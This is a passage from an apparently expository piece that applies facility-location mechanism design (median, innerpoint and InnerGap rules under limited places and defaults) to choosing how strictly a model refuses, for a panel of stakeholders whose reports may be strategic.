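Under fixed priority, the operator sets the order before anyone reports a position, for example by putting hospitals ahead of schools or long-standing customers ahead of new ones. OpenAI's pause on sign-ups worked this way, because existing accounts kept their access and newcomers had to wait. A first-come, first-served queue also counts if it closes before the organisation collects positions.

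Real programmes can mix these rules. OpenAI's controls on access to Daybreak include identity verification, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations. An identity check depends on who applies, but an attestation about intended use is a kind of report, and a firm that wants a laxer model has a reason to describe its work in a way that justifies one. An organisation can find out which rule it actually uses by changing only the stated position in an application and checking whether the decision changes. If staff use their own judgement, it is safest to keep the positions from them until they have given out the places.

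### What happens to everyone else

In the 2018 model, people without a place have a welfare of 0. For everyone else, welfare is again 1 minus distance, with distance measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The stakeholder at 80 would have a welfare of 0.6 with a place at 40, so even a badly fitting place is better than none. Setting welfare to 0 for people without a place suits a shortage that leaves them without the service entirely.

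When only one setting has limited places, people without a place usually keep an existing default. For example, OpenAI's customers without vetted access can still use its general models, with the usual safeguards. Some people may then prefer the default to a place, which conflicts with the assumption in Aziz and colleagues' main theorem that people are never worse off with a place than without one.

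A default can make the limit irrelevant. Suppose everyone without a place gets a model set at 90. The four stakeholders from 70 to 80 are closer to 90 than to 40, so they decline a place. The other five want one, and there are five places. The organisation should therefore compare the number of places with the number of people who would accept one, not with the size of the whole panel.

A default can also give people a reason to misreport, even under fixed priority. Suppose five stakeholders want 32, 32, 60, 90 and 90, the default is 0, and the new setting has one place. The two at 32 are first in line for it, followed by the one at 60. With honest reports the setting is 60. The first stakeholder in line takes the place, because the setting is 28 points from their position and the default is 32 points away. The stakeholder at 60 is left with the default, 60 points from their position.

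If that stakeholder reports 70, the median becomes 70. Both stakeholders at 32 now prefer the default and decline, so the place passes to the stakeholder who lied, who gets a setting only 10 points from what they want. The order of priority stayed the same, but the false report changed who used the place. A lottery has the same weakness if it is held among the people who still want a place once they know the setting. The organisation can prevent this by assigning places before it collects positions and leaving any declined place empty.

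### Sorting a case

To use the table below, the organisation should count only the settings it still has to choose, not any existing default. If a shortage affects the whole service, the organisation should count the shared places once, however many settings there are. The row for several unlimited settings is based on Procaccia and Tennenholtz's result for two settings, as cited by Aziz and colleagues.

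| Settings to choose | Places | Access rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per person | Enough | Each person chooses | The group has nothing to decide |
| One | Enough for everyone | None needed | The median and its relatives are truthful |
| One | Too few | Best true fit | The same rules stay truthful, but the median can fall short of the best total welfare |
| One | Too few | Lottery or fixed priority | The same rules stay truthful if reports cannot affect who gets a place, even indirectly |
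| One | Too few | Admission by report | No even-handed rule is truthful, so the organisation should change the access rule |
| Several | Enough for everyone at each setting | Each person chooses | Truthful rules exist, but without chance none always finds the best result |
| Several | Enough only in total | Assignment by report | Some familiar rules stop being truthful, and the organisation needs a specialised one |
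| Several | Too few in total | Any | Reports may affect both who gets a place and which setting they get, so the organisation should settle who gets a place first |

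## Placing one setting that can serve only some people

Suppose the organisation can supervise only four deployments at the setting it chooses, so only four of the nine stakeholders will get a place. The nine positions are still 5, 10, 12, 15, 40, 70, 72, 75 and 80. Whether stakeholders have a reason to misreport their positions now depends on the access rule as well as the rule that picks the setting. The simplest case is best true fit, where the places go to the people whose true positions are closest to the setting.

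### Why the median stays truthful

Aziz and colleagues derive this access rule from each person's choice of whether to travel to the setting. People who get a place receive 1 minus their distance from the setting, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. People who stay at home get 0, and those who travel but find no place end up below 0 because of the trip, so the k closest people go and the rest stay at home. Auricchio, Clough and Zhang (2024), in *Mechanism Design for Locating Facilities with Capacities with Insufficient Resources*, confirm that this is the only equilibrium when there is a single setting.

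With four places and a setting of 40, the stakeholders at 40, 15 and 12 get places and the one at 80 does not. The fourth place goes to the stakeholder at 10 or the one at 70, who are both 30 points from the setting, so the organisation needs a fixed way to break ties.

If the setting moves towards someone without passing them, they keep any place they had and may gain one they lacked. When it moves 10 points towards them, their own distance falls by 10 points and nobody else's can fall by more, so nobody behind them in the queue can overtake them.

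For the stakeholder at 80, every setting below 60 is worth 0, because at least four other people are closer to it. Just above 60, this stakeholder is closer than the one at 40, so their benefit jumps to about 0.8, then rises to 1 at 80. The benefit curve still has a single peak, with a flat stretch on one side, and flat stretches give nobody a reason to misreport under the median. Given the other eight reports, the stakeholder at 80 can produce only settings from 15 to 40, all of which are worth 0 to them.

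The guarantee is weaker when places are limited, because lying still never helps but may not hurt. When everyone had a place, the stakeholder at 80 would have lost by reporting 10, because the setting would have dropped from 40 to 15. With four places, the same report does them no harm, but the stakeholder at 40 loses their place. The stakeholders at 5, 72 and 75 also get no place whatever they report. They probably won't know this when the organisation asks for their positions, but if they do, goodwill is their only reason to report carefully.

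### Why a limit leaves fewer truthful rules

Some rules prevent people from gaining by lying only if everyone has a place. Suppose the organisation sets the model at 25 or 75, whichever is closer to one particular stakeholder's report. If preferences are symmetric and there is room for all, this stakeholder has no reason to lie, and nobody else can influence the setting.

Suppose there are fewer than nine places, this stakeholder is at 37.5 and the other eight are at 25. An honest report produces a setting of 25, which puts the stakeholder last in the queue with a benefit of 0. A report of 60 produces a setting of 75, which is 37.5 points away from this stakeholder and 50 points away from everyone else. The stakeholder is then first in the queue and gets a benefit of 0.625.

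Aziz and colleagues prove that when k is below n, the truthful rules that don't use chance are exactly the generalized median rules. A rule is truthful in their sense if honesty is each person's best choice whatever the others report and wherever the others' true positions are.

To see why no other rule works, suppose someone at 60 reports honestly and the setting is 40. If everyone else is really at 40, this person is last in the queue, and any setting above 50 would put them first. If everyone else is really at 100, this person is already first, but would still gain from any setting above 40 and up to 50. Under a truthful rule, a false report from this person cannot produce a setting in either range, so it cannot raise the setting at all.

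A report of 40 or more cannot lower the setting either. Suppose a report of 80 produced a setting of 30. Someone truly at 80, with everyone else at 100, would then gain by reporting 60 and getting 40. So every report from 40 upwards must leave the setting unchanged, and the same argument works from the other side. This is the uncompromising property, which only generalized median rules have.

The limit on places matters in the first step. When everyone has a place, a person who prefers 60 gains nothing if the setting jumps from 40 to 80, because both are 20 away. When places are scarce, the same person may gain from the jump because fewer people may compete for places at 80. In effect, the limit makes symmetric preferences lopsided, and how lopsided depends on where other people are.

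If a rule is truthful for one number of places below n, it is truthful for every number below n. The organisation can therefore announce its rule before it knows how many reviewers it will have, and it doesn't have to collect positions again if it hires another reviewer.

The theorem is less convenient for an organisation whose model cannot reach every point on the scale, because the outcome of a generalized median rule moves continuously with the reports and so cannot skip over a gap. Suppose the model can run only at 20 or 70, there are four places, and the organisation rounds the median to the nearer level. Four stakeholders are at 20, one is at 41 and four are at 100. The median of 41 rounds to 20, which leaves the stakeholder at 41 fifth in the queue and without a place. If they report 50 instead, the setting becomes 70. They are then 29 points away, one point closer than the four at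 100, so they get a place and a benefit of 0.71.

When everyone had a place, the organisation could avoid this kind of problem by asking each stakeholder to name a level. That works less well now, because the stakeholder at 41 should name the farther level, and can work this out only by knowing where the others are.

### How much benefit the median loses

The median no longer gives the best total. With four places, the best setting always serves four people who are next to each other on the scale, and it lies between the middle two. That leaves only six groups to compare.

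| People served | Best setting for them | Total distance | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 12, 15 | 10 to 12 | 12 | 3.88 |
| 10, 12, 15, 40 | 12 to 15 | 33 | 3.67 |
| 12, 15, 40, 70 | 15 to 40 | 83 | 3.17 |
| 15, 40, 70, 72 | 40 to 70 | 87 | 3.13 |
| 40, 70, 72, 75 | 70 to 72 | 37 | 3.63 |
| 70, 72, 75, 80 | 72 to 75 | 13 | 3.87 |

The median of 40 yields 3.17, while a setting of 10 yields 3.88, about 1.22 times as much. The median is a sensible compromise when everyone has to use the setting, but when only four people will use it, it is better to put it where four people already agree.

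Aziz and colleagues show that the median's worst-case ratio is 2k/(k + 1) when k is at most (n + 1)/2. With four places this is 1.6. The stakeholder at the median always gets a benefit of 1. The median is also within 50 points of one end of the scale, so the four stakeholders on that side are at most 50 points from it. The other three places therefore add at least 0.5 each, for a total of at least 2.5. No setting could give more than 4, which is 1.6 times 2.5.

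No other truthful rule has a better guarantee with four places. Suppose nine people have slightly different positions, all very close to 50, and the rule puts the setting among them. Because the rule is uncompromising, everyone below the setting can move to 0 and everyone above it to 100 without changing it. At least four people are then at the same end, where a setting would yield 4. The rule yields at most about 2.5, from one person at the setting and three people 50 points away. If the rule puts the setting outside the cluster, say below it, all nine people can move to 100 without changing it. The rule then yields at most about 2, while a setting at 100 would yield 4.

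The loss from using the median can shrink as places become scarcer. Suppose four people are at 0, one is at 50 and four are at 100, so the median is 50. With fewer than nine places, the best setting is 0 or 100, which do equally well. With one place, the median and the best setting both yield 1. The best setting yields 1.33 times as much as the median with two places, 1.6 times with four and 1.29 times with six, and the two are equal again with eight. An organisation that can serve nearly everyone, or only one person, has less reason to worry about using the median.

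### Why not simply choose the best setting

The organisation could collect the nine positions, compare the six groups and pick the best setting, taking the lowest if there is a tie. With honest reports it would choose 10, and the stakeholder at 80 would get nothing.

If this stakeholder reports 75 instead, the reported positions at the top are 70, 72, 75 and 75. These are a total of 8 points from a setting of 72, compared with 12 points for the group at the bottom, so the setting moves to 72. The stakeholder's true position is 8 points from the new setting and they are fourth in the queue, so their benefit rises from 0 to 0.92. All four people at the bottom lose their places.

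A report of 78 would have been enough. Under the mean, people gain by exaggerating, but here the stakeholder gains by appearing more moderate, because the rule favours groups that are close together. This lie is harder to spot, since a report of 78 from someone who wants 80 looks like ordinary imprecision. Aziz and colleagues prove that a rule that always maximises total benefit can be truthful only if k is 1 or n. With one place, the organisation can follow one fixed person, who gets the full benefit of 1.

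An organisation that knows roughly how opinions are spread can often do better than the median, while keeping reports truthful, by using another report in the ordered list. *Designing Optimal Mechanisms to Locate Facilities with Insufficient Capacity for Bayesian Agents* (Auricchio and Zhang, 2024) works out which report to use when there are many people and their positions follow a known distribution. If opinions are spread symmetrically and are most common in the middle, the median is best for any number of places. If they are spread symmetrically but are most common at the two ends, and there are places for a share q of the people, the best choice is the report with a share q/2 of the people below it, or the one with q/2 above it. Either choice puts the setting in the middle of a group just large enough to fill the places.

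In the example q is 4/9, so q/2 is 2/9, which points to the second-lowest of the nine reports. That report is 10, and it gives the best possible total, 3.88. Always taking the second-lowest report is truthful because it is the same as adding seven phantoms at 0 and one at 100 and taking the median.

The gain depends on opinion being divided. In the case that Auricchio and Zhang use to introduce the problem, positions become steadily rarer from one end of the scale to the other, and there are places for 20% of the people. The report a tenth of the way up the list beats the median there, but by less than 1%. With four places, the second-lowest report also has a worse guarantee than the median. If two people are at 0 and seven at 100, it yields 2 when 4 was possible, a ratio of 2, compared with the median's guarantee of 1.6.

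It also decides in advance which camp gets the places. The organisation could toss a coin between the second-lowest report and the second-highest, which is 75 and yields 3.87. Each camp would then have an even chance, and nobody would gain by lying because both rules are truthful. But the stakeholder at 40, the only person the median serves perfectly, would have no chance of a place.

### When reports decide who gets in

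So far, a false report could move the setting but could not make anyone seem closer to it than they were. Now suppose the organisation cannot observe true positions, so it still uses the median report as the setting but gives the four places to the people whose reports are closest to it.

The stakeholder at 80 can gain a place by reporting 40. The setting stays at 40, but the four closest reports are now 40, 40, 15 and 12, so the stakeholder's benefit rises from 0 to 0.60. The stakeholder at 10 or 70 who would have had the fourth place loses it.

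If the others realise this too, the reports become useless. Suppose all nine report 40 and the organisation breaks ties by a fixed list. Anyone who reports something else leaves the median at 40 and goes to the back of the queue, so nobody has a reason to change. The same is true if all nine report 90, even though none of them wants 90. The annotators who wanted their own report to be the median ended up in the same position for the same reason.

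Replacing the median with another rule does not solve the problem. Aziz and colleagues prove that no rule without chance is truthful if it uses the reports to choose both the setting and the people who get in, and meets two conditions. The first is that it admits at least one person but not everyone. The second is a limited form of even-handedness. If one person's report differs from everybody else's, whether that report earns a place must not depend on who made it.

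The proof needs only two of the nine stakeholders, a hospital and a school, and a few cases. Suppose all nine report 75, and the rule admits the hospital but leaves out the school. If the school could get in by being the only one to report 50, it would gain by reporting 50 when it really wants 75. A truthful rule must therefore also leave the school out when it alone reports 50. Because the rule is even-handed, it must also leave the hospital out when the hospital alone reports 50.

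Now suppose the hospital really wants 50 and the other eight want 75. If it honestly reports 50, it gets nothing. If it reports 75, all nine reports are 75 again, and the rule admits the hospital. The hospital gains by lying, so the rule is not truthful.

The argument holds wherever the rule puts the setting, so choosing different phantoms would not help. An organisation that wants truthful reports has to drop one of the conditions, by using chance, no longer treating stakeholders even-handedly, or no longer using the reports to decide who gets in.

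### Lotteries and priority lists

The simplest repair is a lottery with equal odds. The organisation places the setting at the median and draws four of the nine stakeholders at random to be served. Each stakeholder has a 4/9 chance of being served whatever they report, so their report can affect only the setting, and under the median rule they have no reason to lie about their preferred setting.

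Equal odds are fairer than best true fit but less efficient. If all nine stakeholders had places at 40, their total benefit would be 6.45, so four places assigned at random yield 4/9 of that on average, or 2.87. This is 0.30 less than the median gives under best true fit. The expected benefit of the stakeholder at 80 rises from 0 to 0.27, while that of the stakeholder at 40 falls from 1 to 0.44.

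The organisation can recover most of the loss by holding the lottery first and asking only the four winners for their positions. It then puts the setting at the lower of the two middle reports. The winners already have their places, so they have no reason to lie. Across the 126 equally likely draws, the average total benefit is 3.06.

However, always taking the lower middle report would favour a lax model, since the setting would be 15 or below in 81 of the 126 draws. The organisation can instead toss a coin between the lower and upper middle reports, which leaves the total benefit unchanged and keeps reporting truthful.

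A fixed priority list also keeps reporting truthful. Jackson and Nicolò (2001), in *The Strategy-Proof Provision of Public Goods under Congestion and Crowding Preferences*, mention such a rule as an example of what remains truthful when Pareto optimality is not required. It fixes the group of users in advance and applies a generalized median rule to their reports. Nobody gains by lying because reports cannot change who is in the group.

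| Method, with four places | Total benefit |
|---|---|
| Best setting, if the organisation knew every position | 3.88 |
| Median of all nine, places by best true fit | 3.17 |
| Lottery first, then the winners' median | 3.06 on average |
| Median of all nine, then a lottery | 2.87 on average |
| Fixed priority, then the chosen four's median | 2.60 to 3.88, depending on the list |

The priority list does very well if it favours people who agree. If it puts hospitals first and they are the four at the top, their median gives a total of 3.87. If it favours the stakeholders at 5, 10, 75 and 80, the total is only 2.60. Either way, the other five have no say and no place, however strong their case. Jackson and Nicolò observe that any rule that names a definite group must treat people unequally, because it leaves somebody out even when everyone has the same preferences. They leave lotteries for later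 work.

Letting only the people with places choose the setting seems natural if the setting affects nobody else, but a refusal setting probably does affect others. A lax model used by four people can harm people who have no access to it, and some of the stakeholders may be on the panel to represent those people. In that case the organisation should take the median of all nine reports and accept the lower total.

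Jackson and Nicolò also consider people who care how many others have a place. Stakeholders might want few users, because each one slows the reviewers down, or many, because they share the cost. Suppose everyone agrees that k is the ideal number, and a rule is truthful, Pareto optimal and unaffected when people who are left out change their minds. The rule must then always admit exactly k people and choose the position of one of them as the setting. If people's ideal number could be either of two values, the only rules that meet these conditions let one person decide both the setting and the number of users.

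No truthful rule can guarantee a voluntary group, in which everyone with a place wants it and nobody outside wants to join, when the ideal number is below n. Suppose two stakeholders each want a supervised setting only if they have it to themselves, and the rule gives it to the first. The second can take it by falsely claiming to be happy to share. If the first kept the setting alone, the second would now appear to want to join, and if both had it, the first would want to leave. The only stable outcome is to give the setting to the second alone. An organisation should fix the number of places itself instead of asking applicants how much company they would tolerate.

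### When access does not follow true fit

Under best true fit, the median is truthful only if the organisation can tell how well the setting suits each person. Aziz and colleagues assume it can. They also apply the model to types of service, such as a hospital choosing whether to specialise in acute, moderate or mild cases. A doctor can examine a patient to see how well they fit, but nobody can examine a business in the same way to find out how readily it wants a model to refuse.

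A trial can provide some evidence, but businesses can manipulate trials too. During a test week, the stakeholder at 80 could give the model only requests on which a setting of 40 causes no trouble. If the organisation concluded that the setting suited this stakeholder, the stakeholder would gain the same 0.60 as from a false report. Evidence of fit is useful only if it is hard to fake, such as records that the business kept before it knew about the trial.

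The organisation may also have good reasons to give places to people the setting does not suit. Suppose it is running a pilot and wants critics, so it admits the four people whose true positions are farthest from the setting. At a setting of 40, these are the stakeholders at 80, 75, 72 and 5, and the stakeholder at 70 is left out. If the stakeholder at 70 instead reports 15, the median falls to 15, and the four farthest people are those at 80, 75, 72 and 70. The stakeholder at 70 then gets a place worth 0.45 by moving the setting away from their own position.

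People could manipulate the median even though no one used their reports to decide who got a place. They have no reason to misreport if moving the setting closer to their position can never make them lose a place. This condition holds when places go to the people whom the setting truly fits best, or are assigned by lottery or by a priority list drawn up beforehand. It does not hold when places go to critics, so the organisation should choose the critics before it collects positions.

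### When people without a place keep a default

If people without a place keep a default set at 90, only the five stakeholders with positions from 5 to 40 want a place at a new setting of 40. Under best true fit, the four places go to the stakeholders at 40, 15, 12 and 10, and the stakeholder at 5 keeps the default, which is 85 points from their position.

An earlier example showed that a default can make the median manipulable under fixed priority, because a false report can lead people higher on the list to decline. Best true fit avoids this if everyone compares the setting with the default by distance alone. When the setting moves closer to someone who wants a place, any people it draws away from the default lie between that person and the default, on the side away from the setting, so they are farther back in the queue. The person therefore cannot lose a place by telling the truth.

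This protection can fail if some people mind strictness much more than laxity. Suppose the default is 0, there are three places, and the stakeholders' positions are 60, 65, 70, 75 and 100. The stakeholder at 65 prefers the default to any setting above 70. If everyone reports honestly, the setting is 70 and the stakeholders at 65, 70 and 75 get the places. If the stakeholder at 60 reports 100 instead, the setting becomes 75, the stakeholder at 65 declines, and the stakeholder at 60 gets the third place. That stakeholder now has a setting 15 points from their true position, whereas the default was 60 points away.

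As under fixed priority, the remedy is for the organisation to assign places in advance and leave declined ones empty, even though this wastes some places.

A default also changes what counts as a good result, since the new setting matters only to the people who switch to it. Qin, Fang and Liu (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility*, suggest comparing the improvement a rule achieves with the best improvement possible. They study unlimited places, but the measure is just as useful when places are limited. With only the default of 90, the nine stakeholders' total distance is 431 points. A median setting of 40 with four places reduces it to 231. A setting of 10 would serve the four stakeholders at the bottom and reduce it to 125. The best improvement is therefore 306 points, about 1.53 times the median's 200.

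The median can even make the new setting duplicate the default. If the default is at 90, with five stakeholders at 90 and four at 10, the median is 90. The five didn't need a new setting, but their reports kept it from the four who did. Taking the second-lowest report would put the new setting at 10 and satisfy everyone. An organisation with a strict default should therefore consider placing more of its phantoms at the lax end, and should do so before it sees the reports.

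The rule should not simply ignore anyone who reports a position near the default. Reports would then decide who has a vote, and a stakeholder who is happy with the default could report a position farther from it to influence the new setting.

Even with unlimited places, no truthful rule that doesn't use chance can always find the best setting when there is a default. Suppose the default is 50 and two stakeholders are at 30 and 70. A new setting can help only one of them, so the other is left with the default, 20 points away. Say that is the stakeholder at 70. Now suppose that stakeholder were at 80 instead. The best new setting would be 80, which leaves a total distance of 20 points. A rule whose total is always less than 1.5 times the best must keep the total below 30, so it has to put the setting between 70 and 90. But then the stakeholder at 70 could have reported 80 and got a setting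 less than 20 points away, so the rule would not be truthful. Qin and colleagues conclude that no such rule can guarantee a total below 1.5 times the best.

The median's democratic justification is also weaker when people can keep a default. In *Choosing the level of a public good*, Cantala (2004) finds that when people can opt out of a public good, there may be no option that beats every other in a majority vote. Suppose places are unlimited, the default is 90 and five stakeholders prefer 20, 20, 55, 80 and 80. The median is 55. In a vote between 20 and 55, the two who prefer 80 don't care, because they would keep the default either way, so 20 wins by two votes to one. But 80 beats 20, and 55 beats 80, each by three votes to two. An organisation that justifies its median by majority support should first ask how many stakeholders would use the new setting.

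## Placing several limited settings that together serve everyone

A single setting with four places leaves out five of the nine stakeholders. If the organisation can staff a second setting, it may give everyone a place and bring both camps closer to what they want. Suppose the stakeholder at 40 leaves the panel. The other eight are at 5, 10, 12, 15, 70, 72, 75 and 80, and each of two settings has four places. The best pair of settings is 10 and 75, with a total distance of 25 points and nobody more than 5 points away.

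A false report can now pay off either by moving a setting or by changing which one a stakeholder has to use.

### Several settings without limits

Even if each setting has room for everyone, so that people use whichever they prefer, a rule that always chooses the best pair can reward lying. Suppose four people want 2, 50, 50 and 99. The best pair is 50 and 99, which leaves the first person 48 points from the nearest setting. If this person reports 0, the rule chooses 0 and 50, because that pair leaves the person at 99 only 49 points away, while 50 and 99 would appear to leave the first person 50 points away. The liar is then 2 points from a setting instead of 48. Fullerton, Hu and Plaxton (2025) use a similar example in *Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* to show that a lie can divide someone's distance by any factor, however large.

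The endpoint rule avoids this by putting the settings at the lowest and highest reports, here 5 and 80. The people at the two ends get what they want. Anyone between them can move a setting only by reporting a position below 5 or above 80, which pushes that setting further from the one they want. The total distance for the eight stakeholders is 45 points.

The rule can do much worse than that. With one person at 0, six at 90 and one at 100, it chooses 0 and 100, and people's distances from their nearest setting total 60 points. Settings of 0 and 90 would reduce that total to 10. In the worst case, the rule's total for n people is n − 2 times the lowest possible total.

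Fotakis and Tzamos (2012), in *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games*, studied truthful rules that don't use chance and have some finite guarantee for total distance. They proved that with two settings and five or more people, every such rule is either the endpoint rule or has a dictator, someone who always gets a setting at their own position. With three or more settings, no anonymous rule of this kind exists, even if there is only one more person than settings.

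The finite guarantee is harder to achieve than truthfulness, anonymity and Pareto optimality. Walsh (2022), in *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location with Capacity Limits*, notes that a rule can have those three properties by placing its settings, however many it has, at the lowest distinct positions. For the eight stakeholders, such a rule would place two settings at 5 and 10, leaving everyone in the upper camp at least 60 points away.

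Choosing the settings partly at random helps a good deal. Lu, Sun, Wang and Zhu proposed drawing one report at random for the first setting, then drawing a second with probability proportional to its distance from the first. People who care about their average distance have no reason to lie, and the expected total distance is at most four times the smallest possible, however many people there are. Jia (2026), in *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location*, reduces the factor to about 3.52 by sometimes drawing both reports at once, with probability proportional to the distance between them.

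A rule for three settings took longer to find. *Anchoring for Truthfulness* (2026) recounts Procaccia and Tennenholtz's remark that the intuition behind the results for two settings "already collapses" at three. Jia's rule for three settings draws three reports with probability proportional to the product of the gaps between neighbours. The reports 5, 15 and 75 have gaps of 10 and 60, giving a weight of 600, while 5, 10 and 12 have a weight of 10. This rule is truthful on average and has a ratio of 6, but the same method stops being truthful at four settings. Under all these random rules, people can use the nearest setting, which is not always possible when places are limited.

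### How limited places break the endpoint rule

Suppose four people want 0, 30, 40 and 50, and there are two settings with two places each. The endpoint rule chooses 0 and 50. Three people are closer to 50, which has room for only two, so the organisation assigns the two people with the lowest reports to the lower setting. The person who wants 30 therefore gets 0, which is 30 points away.

If the person at 30 reports 45, the two lowest reports are 0 and 40. The organisation then sends the person at 40 to the lower setting and the person at 30 to the upper one, 20 points away. The lie changes only who gets which setting, since neither setting moves. It raises the total distance from 40 to 60 points, because the person at 40 is now 40 points from their setting instead of 10.

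### The innerpoint rule

Aziz and colleagues fix this by moving the settings from the two ends of the ordered list to the middle. With n people and n/2 places at each setting, their innerpoint rule puts the lower setting at the highest report in the lower half of the list and the upper setting at the lowest report in the upper half. People in each half use that half's setting. For the eight stakeholders, the settings are 15 and 70. The total distance is 35 points, and the smallest possible total is 25.

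The rule is truthful because, with the other seven reports fixed, no one can get a setting closer to their position by lying. In the lower half, the stakeholder at 15 already has the setting they want. The stakeholder at 5 gets 15 after any report up to 15. If they report 60, theirs becomes the fourth-lowest report, so the lower setting moves to 60 and they have to use it. If they report 71, they join the upper half and have to use its lowest report, which is now 71. Every lie that changes this stakeholder's setting moves it further up the scale, away from their position. The same argument applies in reverse to the upper half.

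Every setting the stakeholder at 5 can obtain lies above their position, so the proof needs only single-peaked preferences. It holds even for someone who minds strictness far more than laxity. Both settings lie on the same side of each person, or at their position, and everyone prefers the one they get, so the organisation doesn't have to force anyone into a setting. *Facility Location Problems with Capacity Constraints* (Auricchio, Wang and Zhang, 2024) also shows that no group can misreport in a way that benefits one member without harming another.

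With a single limited setting, no even-handed rule could use reports to decide who got in without giving someone a reason to misreport. When several limited settings together serve everyone, the organisation can use reports to assign people to settings, because everybody gets a place and because a person can only get into the other setting by reporting a position beyond their own setting.

The two people in the middle of the list have a lot of power under this rule. If the stakeholder at 15 wanted 60 instead, the lower setting would move to 60, which is 48 to 55 points from the three others who have to use it. The total distance would be 170 points, although 70 was possible.

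Using the median of each half instead can give a stakeholder a reason to misreport. With the stakeholder at 60 in the panel, the lower medians of the two halves are 10 and 72, and this stakeholder is 50 points from the setting for the lower half. If they report 71, they move into the upper half and are 12 points from its setting, while the stakeholder at 70 drops into the lower half and is 60 points from its setting.

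Aziz and colleagues show that this problem is general. A rank rule puts each setting at a fixed rank in the ordered list and fills the settings from the bottom up. With two settings and exactly as many places as people, a rank rule is truthful only if it puts both settings at the same rank, or one on each side of the line that divides the two groups. If the settings are equal in size, only the second type, the innerpoint rule, has a finite guarantee.

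### Why there is no better rule for two equal settings

Walsh proves that for two equal settings with no spare places, any rule that is truthful, anonymous and Pareto optimal must be the innerpoint rule. This holds even if the rule is not required to use fixed ranks.

The core of the proof uses three people, a lower setting with one place and an upper setting with two. If the positions are 20, 40 and 40, Pareto optimality requires settings of 20 and 40. As the third person's position rises gradually from 40 to 100, the upper setting must stay between the second and third positions. It cannot jump, because a jump would give the third person a reason to misreport.

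Suppose the upper setting moves with the third person all the way to 100. The second person, still at 40, is then 60 points from it. If they report 0 instead, they become the lowest and get the lower setting, which moves to 0, only 40 points from their true position. If the upper setting moves only part of the way, either the third person can pull it closer by exaggerating or the second can again gain by switching to the lower setting. The upper setting therefore has to stay at 40, the inner position.

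Walsh extends this to larger groups by adding people one at a time at the far ends of the scale, where they always use the setting on their own side and don't affect the others. By the same argument, the settings stay where they were when these people move inwards to their real positions.

### Why a limit can improve the guarantee

The innerpoint rule's total distance is at most n/2 − 1 times the best possible. For eight people that is 3 times, while the endpoint rule without limits can guarantee only 6 times. In the 2020 preprint of the same paper, Walsh calls this improvement counter-intuitive, since a limit on places seems to make the organisation's task harder.

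This is because the limit also makes the best possible result worse. Suppose five people want 0 and three want 100. The fourth- and fifth-lowest reports are both 0, so the innerpoint rule puts both settings there, for a total distance of 300 points with or without limits. Without limits, settings of 0 and 100 would satisfy everyone, so the best total is 0 and the ratio of the rule's total to the best total is infinite. With four places at each setting, one of the five people who want 0 has to use 100, so the best total is 100 and the ratio is 3.

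A limit also removes the cases that are worst for the endpoint rule. With one person at 0, six at 90 and one at 100, the lowest possible total rises from 10 points to 100 when each setting has only four places, because three of the people at 90 have to share with the person at 0. The innerpoint rule puts both settings at 90 and achieves that total. The better ratio is not a reason to restrict places, because a limit can never improve the total an organisation could achieve if it knew everyone's true position.

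According to a theorem in Walsh's preprint, no truthful rule that avoids chance can guarantee a ratio below n/2 − 1, whether or not it is anonymous. Giving up anonymity would therefore not improve the guarantee, which is 19 for 40 people. Auricchio and colleagues later prove this bound only for anonymous rules. For rules that treat people unequally, they prove that the ratio cannot be below 3 when each setting has more than three places, which is a weaker bound except with eight people, where the two are equal.

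The greatest distance under the innerpoint rule is at most twice the best possible, and no truthful rule that doesn't use randomness can guarantee a lower ratio. The eight stakeholders are an example of this worst case, with a greatest distance of 10 points when the best possible is 5.

### Spare places and unequal sizes

If the stakeholder at 40 rejoins the panel, two settings with four places each are no longer enough. Suppose the organisation provides five places at each, leaving one spare. Walsh's InnerGap rule covers this case by putting the settings at reports n − k and k + 1 in the ordered list, where n is the number of people and k is the number of places at each setting. Either setting has room for everyone who falls between the two, so these people can choose.

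The table shows the results for the nine stakeholders. The best possible total is 53 points in every row. The worst-case ratios come from Auricchio and colleagues, who derive them for a more general version of the rule.

| Places at each setting | Settings | Total distance | Worst-case ratio for nine people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 and 70 | 60 | 3 |
| 6 | 12 and 72 | 53 | 2 |
| 7 | 10 and 75 | 55 | 2.5 |
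| 8 | 5 and 80 | 80 | 7 |

As the number of places grows, the settings move outwards until the rule becomes the endpoint rule. An organisation with eight places at each setting could still use the ranks from the six-place row. Reporting would remain truthful, and the total here would be 53 points instead of 80, but this choice of ranks would have no guarantee. If seven people wanted 0 and two wanted 100, both settings would be at 0, even though eight places at each setting could satisfy everyone.

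The 2020 preprint claims that, apart from a few special cases, no truthful, anonymous and Pareto optimal rule exists for two equal settings with spare places. The published version drops that claim and presents the InnerGap rule instead, so the preprint is out of date on this point.

Settings of different sizes are harder to place. If they differ by one place and there are no spare places, Walsh's InnerChoice rule works. With nine stakeholders and sizes of 4 and 5, it puts the settings at the fourth and sixth reports, 15 and 70, and gives the extra place to the setting closer to the fifth report. The fifth report is 40, which is 25 points from 15 and 30 from 70, so the lower setting gets five places.

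If the sizes differ by two or more and there are no spare places, no rule is both anonymous and Pareto optimal. Suppose eight people have to fit into two settings, one with five places and one with three, and four of them want 0 while four want 100. The smaller setting cannot hold all of either camp, so at least one camp has to use both settings. Walsh's version of anonymity requires that people with the same report get the same setting point, so both settings have to be at one point. But the organisation could then move the smaller setting to 0 or 100, which would help three people and hurt nobody.

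The same conflict would arise even if the organisation knew everyone's true position, so better incentives cannot resolve it, but adding places can. Auricchio and colleagues extend the InnerGap rule to any two sizes, provided that each setting can hold at least half the people, rounded down. With six places in one setting and four in the other, their rule puts the settings at the second and seventh reports. For the eight stakeholders these are 10 and 75, the best possible pair, so one extra place in each setting is enough to remove the conflict. If reviewers can move between settings, the organisation should even out the sizes before looking for a more complicated rule.

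### Three or more settings

With three or more equal settings, at least two places in each and no spare places, anonymity and Pareto optimality again conflict. Suppose there are three settings with three places each, and five people want 0 while four want 50. Each group needs at least two settings, so the groups have to share one. People with the same report must get the same point, so all three settings must be at the same point. The organisation could then help someone without making anyone else worse off by moving the settings apart. If each setting has only one place, the conflict disappears because each person can have their own setting.

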